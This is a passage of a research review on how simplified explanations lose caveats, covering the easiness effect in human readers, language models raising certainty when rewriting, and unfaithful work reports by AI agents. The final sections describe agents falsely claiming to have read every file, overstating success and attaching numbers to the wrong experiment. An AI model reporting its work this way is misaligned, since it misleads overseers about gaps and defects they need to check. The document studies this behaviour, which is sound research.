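Kerwer, Chasiotis and colleagues (2022), in *Straight from the scientist's mouth*, also found that summaries of psychology studies improved laypeople's comprehension and helped them learn. Readers of the summaries were more interested in seeing the full article than readers of the scientific abstracts. In focus groups with laypeople, practitioners and science communicators, Breuer, Stoll and colleagues (2026) heard such summaries described as "a very first clue on the subject", which suggests that at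 least some users know the summaries are incomplete.

These gains matter for safety too. A reader who can't follow a warning is hardly better off than one who never received it.

### The easiness effect

Easy texts also change how readers judge what they have read. The psychologist Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues call this the easiness effect. In their early experiments, laypeople read short arguments for medical claims, most of them invented so that readers would have no prior opinion. Each argument came in two versions that differed only in wording, one with many technical terms and one with familiar words in their place. After the easy version, readers agreed more with the claim, were more confident in their own judgment and felt less need to consult an expert.

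*Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes a 2017 experiment that used real articles. In it, 73 German adults imagined that a friend had asked them about a health claim, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure, and then read an article about it. Each person read two articles from the popular press and two digests for medical professionals. Participants found both kinds credible, but after reading the press articles they agreed more with the claims and were less likely to say that they needed an expert. Using real articles made this experiment more realistic than the earlier ones but less informative about the cause, because the articles differed in content as well as wording.

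Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, then tested 43 students who already firmly believed that humans cause climate change. Each student read four texts of about 240 words. Two blamed human activity and two blamed natural causes, and each pair had one easy and one difficult text. The claim was always in plain words, and only the supporting explanation varied in difficulty. The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

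| Rating after reading | Claim fits beliefs, easy text | Claim fits beliefs, difficult text | Claim contradicts beliefs, easy text | Claim contradicts beliefs, difficult text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Trust in own judgment | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

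Across both kinds of claim, the effects of easiness were large. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation a factor accounts for, was between 0.14 and 0.31, and researchers usually call 0.14 or more large. (Two sentences in the results reverse the effect on the wish for an expert, but the averages and the discussion agree with the table.) But when the claim contradicted the students' beliefs, none of the differences between easy and difficult texts was significant. Scharrer and colleagues conclude that a claim people disagree with, like a difficult text, reminds them of the limits of their knowledge.

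The students had also rated each claim before reading, and those earlier ratings make that conclusion less certain for agreement. For claims that fitted their beliefs, agreement hardly changed after an easy text and fell by about half a point after a difficult one. For claims that contradicted their beliefs, it rose by about half a point after an easy text and hardly changed after a difficult one. Measured as change, the easy text's advantage was about half a point in both cases, so prior beliefs may protect readers less than the final ratings suggest.

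### Weaker and contrary results

Other researchers have found the effect in different settings, though not always in full. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) showed 179 students four animated videos based on either plain language summaries or the scientific abstracts of the same studies. Students found the plain versions easier to understand (5.68 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale). They also rated them more credible (partial eta squared 0.072, a medium effect) and felt more able to evaluate the study (0.028, a small effect).

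But students who saw the plain versions did not feel significantly more able to make a decision without further information (3.14 against 2.92), and they were just as interested in finding out more. This part of the effect matters most for an overseer, because further information could reveal an omission. Salzmann and colleagues suggest that their question may have put people on guard by mentioning experts, but the text experiment by Kerwer's group had used the same question and found an increase. The effect is not confined to students, since professional practitioners who read educational research also felt less dependent on expertise after an easy text in another experiment.

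Technical features such as references and details of method can also make a text more credible, which Salzmann and colleagues describe as a "scientificness effect". One experiment compared this effect directly with that of easy language and found that only the scientific features raised credibility. A difficult report might therefore impress an overseer instead of making them cautious.

Warnings weaken the easiness effect but don't remove it. Telling readers that a topic is complex or disputed reduced some parts of the effect. Labelling a text as disputed by fact-checkers made people more sceptical and more inclined to consult an expert, but they still found easy texts more persuasive than difficult ones. A four-and-a-half-minute video in which Salzmann and colleagues explained the effect to their students made no measurable difference.

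Writers who admit uncertainty may also lose credibility. *Individual Uncertainty and the Uncertainty of Science* reports two studies in which laypeople who recognised more clearly that findings were tentative also found the text less credible. This gives writers a reason to leave out doubts, even when they aren't seeking news coverage.

### A missing warning and a confident reader

An omission does less harm when the reader suspects it and asks. Simplification can remove a warning and also keep the reader from suspecting that anything is missing. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* quotes Scharrer's group as suggesting that simplified texts may give readers the impression of "a fairly complete picture". Suppose an AI system tells an office manager that a software update has passed its tests and is ready to install. The full test log shows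 that nobody tried the update on the older machines in the accounts department, but the short message gives the manager no reason to ask about this. The manager couldn't have interpreted the log, but its unfamiliar terms might have prompted a call to an engineer, who would have spotted the problem.

This combination is an inference from separate findings. The audits counted missing information without testing readers, and the experiments that varied only the wording did not test whether readers noticed a missing caveat. Those experiments also recorded what people said they would do, with nothing at stake. Some of the added confidence may be justified, because people who understand a text better can judge it better. Experiments with invented claims can't settle this, because there is no right answer to compare the readers' judgments with.

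Keeping explanations difficult would not solve the problem. In the climate experiment, students agreed with claims less when the wording was difficult than when it was easy. The drop was about the same for claims that fitted their beliefs, which were broadly correct, as for the other claims, which were wrong. Difficult wording made readers warier but no better at telling sound claims from unsound ones. An overseer who responded this way would refer both good and bad work to an expert, who would have to do most of the checking.

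## Do language models drop caveats when they rewrite for less expert readers?

When a press officer or a Cochrane author leaves out a caveat, the cause could be a wish for headlines, a word limit or the effort to write simply. These causes are easier to separate with language models, because researchers can give a model the same passage several times with different instructions, then compare thousands of rewrites with their sources. Since 2025 several groups have made such comparisons using research papers and medical reports, and found that models often broaden claims and make them sound more certain. Nobody has yet shown that writing for a less expert reader is the cause, and in one experiment rewriting in simpler language changed the certainty of claims less often than ordinary paraphrasing did.

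### Broader claims in summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their sources. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts from journals such as *Nature* and the *Lancet*, and 600 were summaries of full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of the following:

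- made a claim about a whole category without saying how many members it covered, as in "parental warmth is protective" (linguists call this a generic)
- reported a result in the present tense, when the past tense would have tied it to the people studied
- recommended an action instead of describing a finding.

One trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the dose, the placebo and the length of the trial, which a parent considering years of treatment would want to know. It also added the word "safe", although the conclusion of the original text did not mention safety.

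Abstracts can also contain generalised conclusions, so the relevant measure is how many more the summaries contain. The table shows the results for 100 medical abstracts when the prompt asked only for a summary.

| Text | Share with a generalised conclusion |
|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% |
| Claude 2 | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% |
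| DeepSeek | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% |

Peters and Chin-Yee tried two other prompts. One told the models to avoid inaccuracies, but it made most of them worse. Across all three prompts, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 exceeded the abstracts by 26 to 73 percentage points.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did best. Their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts in how often they generalised. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this is weak evidence that it avoids generalising, because it did so in 40 summaries, twice as many as the abstracts, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. ChatGPT-4.5 generalised in 41 and narrowly passed it. Each Claude version also generalised more than the one before.

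Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full articles with human summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined as for the human writers (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). But the human writers were specialists writing for other specialists, and summaries by university press officers might have compared less well with the models' summaries. The comparison included no Claude model.

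These figures are based on wording alone, regardless of the evidence behind it. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as much as adding an unsupported recommendation. New recommendations were rare, at least in the older models, which added them in 3 to 6 of 200 summaries. The prompts also didn't specify a reader, so the study tested summarising in general, not simplifying for laypeople.

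### How readers take an unqualified claim

Changing "reduced" to "reduces" affects readers, even though the change may look trivial. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees (mostly psychologists or biomedical researchers) to rate on five-point scales how widely research conclusions applied and how credible they were. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests").

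Participants rated generics as applying more widely than past-tense claims (by 0.36 points) and hedged claims (by 0.30). Laypeople interpreted generics more broadly than psychologists did (by 0.32 points) and biomedical researchers did (by 0.48), and found them more credible than either group did. When the past tense replaced the present, both groups of specialists lowered their ratings of breadth by more than laypeople did. Laypeople therefore interpret an unqualified claim more broadly than a specialist who might have written it, and putting the claim in the past tense narrows their interpretation less. Experts from unrelated fields did not differ significantly from laypeople in how broadly they interpreted generics.

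Peters and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the same items. Both models rated generics as broader and more credible than laypeople did, and ChatGPT-5's credibility ratings were a full point higher. The researchers also asked which wording would best report a significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Among the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its answers, often with the justification that it was easiest for non-experts to interpret and use.

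This is the most direct hint that a model might drop a qualification for the sake of a lay reader. It is only a hint because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, and choosing between four sentences differs from rewriting a report. DeepSeek mostly chose the same wording as the human participants.

### Changes in certainty

A rewrite can keep the scope of a claim and still make it sound more settled. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite 397 single-sentence scientific findings, first as a paraphrase and then in the style of a *New York Times* journalist. The models also rewrote 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, both as a paraphrase and in simpler language for patients. Another model, which agreed with the human raters' consensus more than the average rater did, judged whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain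 than its source. The table shows how often certainty rose or fell.

| Model | Scientific finding, paraphrase | Scientific finding, news style | X-ray sentence, paraphrase | X-ray sentence, patient language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
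| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

News style changed certainty most for every model. Patient language changed it less often than a plain paraphrase did for every model except Gemini.

The next table splits the changes by direction. Belem and colleagues also scored the rewrites with an older classifier, which rates each text separately and misses many small differences. All figures are averages over five models, except the judge's figures for X-ray sentences, which cover only the GPT, Claude and Gemini models because the published results for the others can't be split by direction.

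| Task | More certain (judge) | Less certain (judge) | More certain (classifier) | Less certain (classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific finding, paraphrase | 27% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Scientific finding, news style | 40% | 25% | 22% | 14% |
| X-ray sentence, paraphrase | 19% | 8% | 10% | 1% |
| X-ray sentence, patient language | 12% | 8% | 5% | 1% |

The two measures give different rates for these changes but show the same pattern for X-ray sentences. Rewriting in patient language raised certainty in fewer sentences than paraphrasing did, and lowered it in about as many. With both tasks in each subject combined, Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it for X-ray sentences, but did both about equally often for scientific findings. Llama also did both about equally often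 for scientific findings, but lowered certainty more often for X-ray sentences.

Most of these changes were slight. If only clear differences count, the rate in news style falls from 44–75% to 4–16%. But averages understate the risk for the sentences that were originally most tentative. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of at least half of the least certain scientific findings. For X-ray sentences, the figure was 25–30%. Warnings about possible problems are usually tentative, so the caveats lost are often the ones an overseer most needs.

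When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased its own output, the share of X-ray sentences that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. In one case, "there could be tiny pleural effusions" (small amounts of fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The share that sounded less certain barely changed. For scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. The medical pattern resembles what happened to the Columbia analysis as it moved up the hierarchy, and could recur wherever one AI system summarises another's summary.

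In longer texts, the direction was similar but the rates were lower. When models rewrote or summarised whole abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. For whole X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of 2% to 5% of the claims. Belem and colleagues have not checked this version of the judge against human raters. It also scores only claims that appear in both texts, so it does not count a deleted warning as a change in certainty.

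### Why patient language did better than paraphrase

Of the two X-ray tasks, rewriting in patient language had better results than paraphrasing, the opposite of what we would expect if simplifying removed caveats. The most likely explanation is the difference in instructions. The patient-language prompt required the models to preserve all clinical information, leave out nothing medically important and add no interpretation, while the paraphrase prompt required only a one-sentence paraphrase. The comparison may therefore reflect the careful instructions and provide little evidence about the effect of simple words. The patient-language prompt also called for simpler, clearer language with less jargon, but didn't mention a patient.

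The wording of hedges may also matter. A writer who is removing jargon has no reason to change "may" and "could", which are already plain words, whereas a writer who is paraphrasing is supposed to vary the wording. Technical hedges are more vulnerable because the writer has to translate them. In one simplified X-ray report, an area of the lung described as "concerning for pneumonia" became "a strong likelihood of pneumonia". But another report said that a shadow on the lung, "if real", was new but could be an artefact, and the simplified version put the doubt more plainly, saying it was "unclear whether this is a genuine finding". The consumer edition of the MSD Manuals also made the doubt about the causes of appendicitis plainer.

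Two sentences are too few to show how often either thing happens, but they suggest that simplification does the most harm to warnings written in specialists' shorthand, such as a radiologist's "cannot exclude".

### Faults that the source already contains

A model can also pass on a distortion that was already in the source text. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 cancer trials whose main results were not statistically significant. Each trial had two abstracts, one with spin and one that earlier researchers had edited to remove it. In one pair, the abstract with spin concludes that a treatment was "at least as effective" as its comparator, while the edited one concludes that it was "not more effective". Twenty-two models rewrote both versions for a fifth-grader, a child of about ten. Three models then read the simplified texts and rated from 0 to 10 how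 likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

Ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from the abstract with spin, depending on the rating model. Both abstracts described the same trial, so the gap came from how they presented the results. The gap was about as large for the original abstracts, so simplification passed the spin on without clearly adding to it. In a second set of 150 abstracts, where a model had removed the spin, the gap was 0.8 to 1.7 points.

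No laypeople rated these summaries, and the effect on laypeople may be smaller. Models are more easily swayed by spin than experts are. In the earlier study, spin in the original abstracts raised experts' ratings of benefit by 0.71 points and the 22 models' ratings by an average of 3.38. A model overseer could therefore be more easily swayed by spin than a human one.

An abstract may be a poor source for a simplified explanation even if it contains no deliberate spin. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026), a language model scored how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, abstracts stated it more strongly than discussion sections. A model that can read only the abstract, perhaps because of a paywall, starts from the stronger version. Papers may also be losing hedges. In *SciZoom*,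 Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) found 23% less hedging in machine-learning papers submitted after the release of ChatGPT than in earlier ones. The drop may have other causes, and it does not concern writing for lay readers. But if AI-assisted writing contributed to it, some caveats are lost before anyone asks for a simpler version.

### Model-written and human-written summaries

People who need a plain language summary often have to choose between one written by a model and one written by a person, which may also be incomplete. Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain-Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, compared 18 summaries by ChatGPT-4o with 18 by people in a randomised, blinded study. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, say such work shows that model-written summaries can be as readable and informative as human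 ones, or more so. But they also cite a crowdsourced evaluation in which readers rated both kinds about equally but understood the human-written summaries better.

Chan and colleagues tested whether tailoring a summary to its reader improves comprehension. Fifty laypeople each read three expert-written Cochrane summaries. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot built on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary from the review's abstract and the conversation. Comprehension scores averaged 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the tailored ones. Twenty-seven readers scored higher with the tailored summaries, and 13 scored lower. In some of the larger declines, the conversation had led to speculation or moved away from the main findings.

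The gain may not be due to the tailoring, because everyone read the expert summaries first, and the tailored versions came with a conversation and differed in length and style. The comprehension questions covered the purpose and results of each study but deliberately left out details of method, so a reader could score full marks without learning that the evidence was weak. Readers also rated the tailored summaries higher on all nine measures of quality, including how faithful they seemed. As with the easiness effect, their satisfaction was a poor sign that the explanation had worked, because the ratings had almost no relation to how much readers had understood.

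Chan and colleagues then generated summaries with five models to see what problems tailoring caused. When GPT-5.2 had no information about the reader, the source supported 97.6% of the claims that restated it. With personal information, the figure was 92% to 95%, depending on the kind of information. Excerpts from the medical literature supported 64% of the explanations that the model added itself when it had no information about the reader, and 49% to 54% when it did. Some of the unsupported explanations may still be true, since the check used only five excerpts. Tailoring also led some models to introduce or reinforce biased views of social groups. This happened in up to 6.5% of summaries by the small model Qwen3-4B when the prompt included the reader's life story. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 did not do this in any of the tests.

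These checks look for unsupported statements and biased framing. A summary that omitted every side effect could pass them all.

### Omitted harms and risks

Direct counts of missing information are scarce, and most come from summaries for professionals. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that searches medical records for details that a summary has left out. In a test on 25 model-written summaries of hospital stays, two doctors independently reviewed the ten most likely omissions from each. Both doctors agreed on at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries, and on an average of 2.84 per summary. The true number could be higher, because they reviewed only ten candidates per summary. But deciding what is meaningful is difficult. At least one doctor considered 141 of the 250 candidates meaningful, and both did for only 71.

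These summaries were not for patients, so simplifying for laypeople can't explain the omissions. The omissions show that a model can leave out important details even when its reader could have understood them.

Older studies of medical evidence summaries also found missing content. Ovelman, Kugley and colleagues (2024), in *The use of a large language model to create plain language summaries*, judged only one of ten summaries by Claude 2 fully comprehensive. *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization* (2023) attributes the potential for harm mainly to misinterpretation and missing content, and less to invented facts. It also found a higher proportion of invented facts in the human-written summaries, so human writing isn't automatically a safe standard of comparison.

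Whether an omission matters depends on the reader. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a framework for evaluating summaries of clinical trials, has different criteria for doctors and patients. The criteria for doctors include accurate reporting of adverse events, doses and patient selection. Those for patients include comparing risks with benefits and not playing down adverse findings. A patient's version could therefore safely leave out the dosing schedule, but not the chance of a serious side effect. No published study appears to measure how often a model's lay version omits a harm that its expert version includes.

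A rewrite can also mention a risk but describe it misleadingly. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated predictions about events such as floods, cancer and severe drug reactions. The models had to choose one phrase for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the prediction was. They lost marks for using a stronger phrase for a lower number than for a higher one. The models usually gave the same answer to the same question, but their phrases did not follow the numbers reliably, especially for uncertainty. Supplying the exact figures did not solve the problem. A manager who reads only the words might therefore learn roughly how likely a failure is, but not how uncertain that estimate is.

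### Audience, length and genre

None of these experiments isolated the effect of the reader's expertise. To do that, researchers would have to give a model the same source, length limit and accuracy instructions, and change only the description of the reader. Yun and colleagues specified a ten-year-old reader but did not ask the models for a second version aimed at doctors. In the X-ray experiment, the accuracy instructions changed along with the style.

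The evidence about length is better. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty, as expected if models save words by cutting hedges. But news style still had an effect after they controlled for length. Several models raised certainty in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of their source's length. Cutting hedges to save space is therefore only part of the explanation.

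Genre probably accounts for some of the rest. The news prompt asked for a journalist's sentence, and journalists write "scientists have discovered" where a paper has "these studies provide evidence". When the same judge compared the scientific findings with real news reports of them, it found changed certainty in 23.9% of cases, against 44% to 75% for the models. This suggests that the models changed certainty more often than the genre required, although the journalists worked under different conditions and may have known more about the research.

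So it is unknown whether models drop more or fewer caveats when they write for less expert readers, or how large the difference is. Writing for these readers gives a model reasons to cut detail, but also a reason to spell out doubts that a specialist would infer.

### From small and older models to current ones

Most of these tests used small models, because they are cheap to run thousands of times, or old ones, because the studies began years ago. Belem and colleagues repeated two of their tasks with larger models from the same companies. When rewriting in news style, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed certainty 75% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 56% of the time. The full GPT-5.4 changed certainty about as often as its smallest version, but raised it less often (15% against 23%). Larger models were not consistently better at paraphrasing X-ray sentences. Claude Opus 4.7 raised certainty in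 17% of these paraphrases and GPT-5.4 in 16%, compared with 20% and 21% for the smallest versions.

Newer models are sometimes less careful than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee found that ChatGPT-4o generalised more than GPT-4 Turbo, and LLaMA 3.3 more than LLaMA 2, although ChatGPT-4.5 reversed the trend. The researchers suggest that training models to please human raters may reward confident, widely applicable answers.

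The old figures therefore don't establish whether a current model keeps or drops caveats. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, and a user has to test each one on the task in question to find out. The more reassuring result, for patient language, is also less certain, because Belem and colleagues ran the larger Claude, GPT and Gemini models on news style and paraphrase, the tasks with the most distortion, and did not report how they performed on that task.

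## What is missing from the reports AI agents write about their own work?

In the rewriting experiments, researchers gave a model a finished text and could compare its rewrite with the original. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by opening files, running commands and editing code. When it then explains its own work, overseers can compare the explanation only with the transcript, the record of everything the agent did, and few of them read it.

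### The report as the overseer's main source

Developers often hand a task to a coding agent, do something else and come back to a report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that this report often becomes the main account of what the agent changed and established. Developers use it to decide what to accept and what to investigate. Some developers practise "vibe coding", describing what they want in ordinary language and barely looking at the code. An agent that resumes the work in a new session also needs the report as a record of what has already happened. A false claim in one report can therefore become an assumption in the next piece of work.

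In one conversation in their data, a user complained that a program could not find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" when other parts of the program look for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's routine had discarded every instruction to create a table because each one began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, but it had no evidence that the change worked.

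### Files that nobody read

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents accurately report how much of a task they have done. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews a folder of 100 to 519 files and writes a one-page brief. One task is to advise whether a payments service is ready for release, and another is to check a collection of mathematical proofs. The prompts ask the agents to state how they scoped the review and do not pressure them to exaggerate.

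The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent saw at least one line that appeared only in that file. A separate model then read each report from an incomplete review, along with the list of untouched files, and judged whether the report admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or falsely claimed a complete review. When the researchers repeated this judgment eight times, 91% of the reports got the same verdict every time.

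Twelve models completed 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. The reports on 80.4% of those runs were misleading, either by omission or by a false claim. The table shows how five of the models reported their incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
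| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 admitted gaps about equally often, but their other reports misled in different ways. An overseer who checked each statement about coverage against the transcript would catch most of Fable 5's misleading reports. The same check would miss most of Grok-4.6's, because those reports left out the gaps without falsely claiming a complete review.

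Some of the false claims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proof files in full, but it had opened only one. Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", but it had not opened 46 of them. One of those 46 contained a defect that its review missed.

The omissions are harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the same service. As in the Columbia example, this was true but misleading. An agent can compile a file without reading it, and this agent never opened 85 of the modules.

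An honest report doesn't need much space or technical language. In one review of the proofs, Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 line by line, and described 113 unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you". A manager who knows no mathematics could act on that by asking somebody to read the rest.

### Defects behind the gaps

To test whether the unread files mattered, Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each folder, such as a disabled fraud alarm and a nightly backup that reported success while failing. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of these defects. Agents that skipped files without saying so in their reports missed 42.0%, and those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, about 1.8 times the rate for agents that touched every file.

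Most of the missing information was lost before the agent wrote anything. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. The one person who could have sent the agent back to look further could not see this gap from the report.

Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8% of defects, the highest rate of any group. Many of these admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were especially hard to spot. The figure of 1.8 also combines easy and hard tasks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of incomplete reading. But an overseer who knows that a review is incomplete has a reason to look further, even if the review found little.

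An agent can also truthfully claim a complete review and still miss defects. The full reviews missed about a third of the defects, and 17.8% of these reviews covered less than half of the lines. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off, some of its reports restated the faulty step correctly and approved the proof, so the reader would see a valid argument that was not in the file.

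Agents can also delegate parts of a task to subagents, which report back. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers either required or prohibited delegation. Delegation raised the share of planted defects that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6% and cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, but admissions fell by a much larger proportion, from 66 to 12, so agents that delegated were less likely to disclose that a review was incomplete. Uncertainty absorption between the subagents and the main agent might explain this, but the experiment did not test that.

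These rates come from only five tasks, which the researchers made demanding because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. They should not be taken as rates for ordinary work.

### Reports from real software projects

Yang and colleagues provide a better estimate for ordinary work. They sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared each report with the records of the agent's work. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond them. They did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test. They also did not count omissions, so the share of misleading reports could be higher.

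The researchers classified another 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated its success, for example by announcing that a feature worked when the records did not establish it. This is certainty inflation applied to the agent's own work, as when "I changed the code that should create the tables" becomes "the tables now exist". In other cases, the agent misreported what it had observed, cited evidence that did not support its claim or gave a faulty technical explanation.

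Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time. But this collection includes only problems that a user noticed. The user with the missing tables could notice the problem without expertise because the error messages came back. If a report omits a weakness that matters only during an attack or a rare failure, a less expert user may see nothing wrong for months.

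### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Agents also write research papers, and these often leave out where a number came from. In a benchmark called Into the Unknown, nine agents each wrote a paper on each of fifteen open research problems. A model that judged the papers' integrity passed only 21 of the 135. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims in 18 of the papers by hand to see whether the agents had invented their results. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

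Suppose an agent writes in a paper that a new detector finds 95% of faulty parts in a factory. The agent did measure 95%, but on clean laboratory images, and the detector did worse on images from the factory. An overseer who searches the files for "95%" will find it and feel reassured. In the sample, this kind of check would have accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

The exact number of failed papers is less certain. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model judge 30 of the papers with the same criteria, it passed twice as many as the first. They also describe InnovationEval, another study in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result on each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, so a reader would overestimate the method even if every submitted number were correct.

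Some failures are not visible in the report. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight combinations of models and supporting software each attempt 100 research tasks. Each task ran from the first idea to a written report, which the agent then reviewed itself. The researchers identified 45 patterns of failure in the 800 runs, including describing a method that the agent never ran.

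They also compared two automated judges on 50 runs that experts had already labelled. One judge received only the transcript, gave its verdict in a single pass, and found 63.5% of the failures the experts had identified. The other could also open the code, logs and data, and found 80.7%. The second judge also had more detailed instructions, so access may not explain the whole difference. An overseer who reads only the final report has less information than either judge.

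### Papers with too many caveats

Agents don't always present their work as better than it is. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, mainly for weak experiments and poor reasoning. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the logs and code that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion.

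The agents gave up attractive claims when test results contradicted them. One planned to report that training a model to have a certain personality trait also changes behaviour that the training did not cover, but it dropped this claim when an early test found no effect. Later it tested a rival method under equal conditions, and the result overturned its paper's new headline claim. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught all five. When the researchers repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent also reported a negative result instead of inventing a positive one.

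The agents in these studies had unusually critical readers. Other AI systems repeatedly reviewed the drafts, and the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. That may be why the papers were much more candid than the briefs in OverclaimBench, although two papers are too few to tell.

The added caveats did not make the papers informative. One human reviewer called the prose "dense and heavily hedged" and said it often obscured what the agent had done. The other praised the thorough list of limitations but could not quickly tell which points were important. In the paper he reviewed, the agent had tested a handful of a model's internal signals, found none useful, and concluded that no such signal would help. He called this conclusion "a huge leap". An AI reviewer had already raised the same objection, but among many minor ones, and the agent gave them all similar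 weight.

The first versions of both papers were so hard to read that Kirgis and colleagues asked the agents to make them more accessible. This is close to a direct test of simplification, because the same agent reported the same work twice. The researchers show the papers before and after the rewriting but don't count the caveats it removed or kept. The reviewers' complaints suggest that many hedges survived. But the intended readers were still specialists, so the request was for clearer writing, not for an explanation that a less expert overseer could follow.

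### Was the less expert reader the cause?

These studies show that agents' reports often leave out information that could change an overseer's decision. None of them tested whether writing for a less expert reader causes these omissions, because they didn't compare reports written for readers with different levels of expertise.

Simplification probably doesn't explain the false claims. In one security audit, Fable 5 wrote "I read the full service source" after opening 41 of 100 files. "I read 41 of the 100 files" would have been just as short and easy to understand. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded reports that merely look complete.

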